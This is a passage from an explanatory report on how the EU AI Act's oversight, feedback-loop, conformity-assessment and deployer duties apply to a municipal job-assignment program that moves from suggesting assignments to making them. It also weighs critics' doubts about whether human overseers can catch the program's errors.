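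The works department's classifier sorts pothole reports and doesn't evaluate people, so it is probably not high-risk. The gas reports are a harder case, because a misfiled one could endanger someone. But the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines limit the critical-infrastructure category to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure. A program that sorts reports does not do that.

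Wendelin's assembly dashboard is a closer case. It uses a worker's age, experience and finger speed to estimate what she has learned, and can stop her from giving a step to the robot. That looks like allocating tasks by personal traits, though its formula may not count as AI. The oncology researchers proposed software that raises an alert when someone approves a plan too quickly, which might count as monitoring workers. An employer that uses software to supervise its overseers could therefore take on a second set of duties.

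Annex III has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare for an assessment that a person makes. In a handover, this exception matters most when the system moves from asking to suggesting. Cuatrecasas notes that a system no longer counts as preparatory once it produces a specific recommendation, and that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, keeping a person in the process doesn't change the classification. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, adds that calling a system "assistive" doesn't exempt it either.

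### The five abilities in Article 14

Suppose the works department is in an EU city and buys a second program, which assigns repair jobs to individual crew members. It learns from the dispatcher's choices and from records of how fast each person works and how often a repair fails. Because it allocates tasks by individual behaviour, it is high-risk under the Act.

*Article 14*, as currently published by the European Commission, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

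| Ability | Example for the dispatcher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it has seen few night jobs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she tends to accept the name on the screen |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 0.9 beside a name predicts her own choice, not a good repair |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can give the job to someone else |
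| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt all automatic assignments |

The second ability is the weakest protection. In the 1992 gauge experiment, people with steady software missed about two-thirds of its failures despite being warned. That warning was about the software rather than their own habits, but the result gives little reason to expect much from awareness alone.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the last two abilities make the dispatcher a switch. Article 14 requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, the article allows act mode as long as a person can step in. It doesn't specify whether that person must be able to do so before the decision takes effect. The word "reverse" suggests that a later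 correction may be enough, though that would help little once the crew has driven out.

### Feedback loops in systems that keep learning

If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, an unofficial consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

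The dispatcher's program could create two such loops. If it suggests Marek for a blocked drain because he has been fast before, and she accepts in a hurry, the program stores her acceptance as a new example, much as the injury autocoder's own codes got into its training data. Marek also gets faster with more practice on drains, while Ines gets no chance to improve her record. Training the program on an audit sample would weaken the first loop, but the department would have to send Ines to some drains to weaken the second.

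Article 15 does not define "biased" or "continue to learn". A wrong answer that the system repeats may not be legally "biased" if it disadvantages nobody in particular. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its supplier retrains it once a year. Article 10 partly fills this second gap by requiring providers to examine their training data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

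### When a learned change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that manage workers, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body. It has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

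A system that learns doesn't automatically need a new assessment. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider also has to list them in the instructions for use.

This allows a provider to plan a handover. The documentation might state that the program may assign jobs of a given type on its own once it has been right on at least 380 of 400 cases that an expert decided blind. The handover would then be a planned change. A promise that the program "will become more autonomous as it learns" would be a much weaker basis for calling the change planned, but the Act sets no standard for how precise the plan must be.

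The program can also take over more of the dispatcher's work without any change of settings. If the threshold for acting stays at 0.95 while the program's confidence scores rise, the share of jobs it assigns alone might grow from a fifth to four-fifths. The provider foresaw that the program would learn, but perhaps not how few jobs would be left for the dispatcher. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy, so the provider would have good reason to review the oversight measures even if no new assessment is due.

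A deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's duties. If the provider's instructions allow only suggestions and the department switches on automatic assignment, the department risks taking on those duties for a system it didn't build and may not understand.

### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the department's duties as a deployer. The department must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must monitor the program and suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. It must also keep any of the program's logs that it controls for at least six months.

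Those logs may not show whether anyone is checking. The Act requires that a system can record events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring its operation. It expressly requires a record of who verified the result only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require the job program to record which suggestions the dispatcher rejected or how long she looked at each. Six months of logs is also short compared with the seven years in which AccComp's accountants lost their skill.

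Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer has to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be "subject to" it. The crews clearly are, but the dispatcher's right to this notice is less certain because the program doesn't make decisions about her, even though she may lose more of her job than anyone else. This duty is only to inform, but duties to consult workers under other laws remain in force, according to the part of the Act's preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92*. Member states may give workers stronger protection.

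Because the department is a public body, it has a further duty under Article 27. Before first using the program, it must assess the program's effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how it will implement human oversight. It must update that description if it goes out of date.

### From asking to suggesting to acting

The table applies these rules to the job program at each step.

| Step | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
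|---|---|---|
| Ask | Assessment, competent overseers and notice to the crews, if the supplier intends the program to assign jobs | Whether software that only stores answers is already an AI system |
| Suggest | Means to interpret and override suggestions, and measures against feedback loops | How many wrong suggestions the dispatcher must catch |
| Act | Oversight that fits the greater autonomy, a way to stop the program, and an updated rights assessment | How many assignments she must check, and how soon |

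The duties may begin earlier than a manager expects. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a program sold for assigning jobs is probably high-risk even while the dispatcher still makes every choice. That period would be the best time to measure how well she works unaided, but the Act doesn't require it.

The missing catch rate matters most in suggest mode. Suppose two cities use the same program, which is right on 95 per cent of jobs. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 50 are wrong. In one city the dispatcher catches 80 per cent of the errors and lets 10 through, while in the other the dispatcher catches 14 per cent and lets 43 through. The Act requires the provider to declare the program's accuracy and to test it against thresholds set in advance. Those figures would be the same in both cities because they don't measure how many errors the dispatcher catches.

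Moving to act mode requires a new conformity assessment if the supplier did not plan for the move and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in place, may also restrict even a planned move. It limits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Assigning a single drain job hardly has such an effect, but a pattern of assignments that determines someone's pay might.

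No article expressly requires the dispatcher to maintain her ability to work without the system. An authority could read such a duty into the word "competence", since someone who can no longer judge an assignment would struggle to oversee it. That reading is sensible, but the Act sets no test or minimum hours of practice. It also does not ensure that anyone can do the work after a suspension. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

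### Timetable, guidelines and standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date covers the job program, and the second would cover colonoscopy software.

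Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply either way. A private company could therefore install a learning program in November 2027, let it move from suggesting to acting over the next two years, and argue that its design never changed. A regulator might answer that the move to automatic action is a significant design change.

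A weaker duty already applies to all AI systems, including the clerk's classifier. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the amendments in its recitals. Standards could settle much of what Article 14 leaves open, because a provider that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if an oversight standard isn't ready.

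Guidance is also incomplete. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) gave 23 June 2026 as the closing date for consultation on the classification guidelines, and The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft in November. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those guidelines would be the natural place to explain what effective oversight means.

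### Whether people can do what the Act expects

Critics think the Act expects too much of overseers. Walter, an interviewee in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. He argues that people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how the system reached them.

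Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can't control how many telephones the dispatcher answers while she reviews suggestions. The paper also questions whether authorities can enforce a duty of awareness. An inspector could verify that the dispatcher attended a course, but would learn more from the share of planted errors she catches.

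Defenders of the Act can point out that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and oversight deals in particular with the risks that remain after the other requirements are met. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". If tests showed that trained dispatchers missed most wrong assignments, an authority could argue that the program fails this requirement, regardless of the warnings in its manual.

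This is a good answer to the charge that the law treats a human approver as a sufficient safeguard. The objection about enforcement remains, because the law doesn't require anyone to run the test that would reveal ineffective oversight. A provider could meet the formal requirements without ever learning what share of errors the dispatcher catches.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends an alternative from a scholar named Green. An institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system before using it, and the decision would then face democratic review. The rights assessment in Article 27 partly meets this standard for public bodies, which must describe their oversight measures and report the results to an authority. To come closer to Green's proposal, the EU could also require evidence that those measures work, such as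 the share of errors caught in a trial by the people who will oversee the system.
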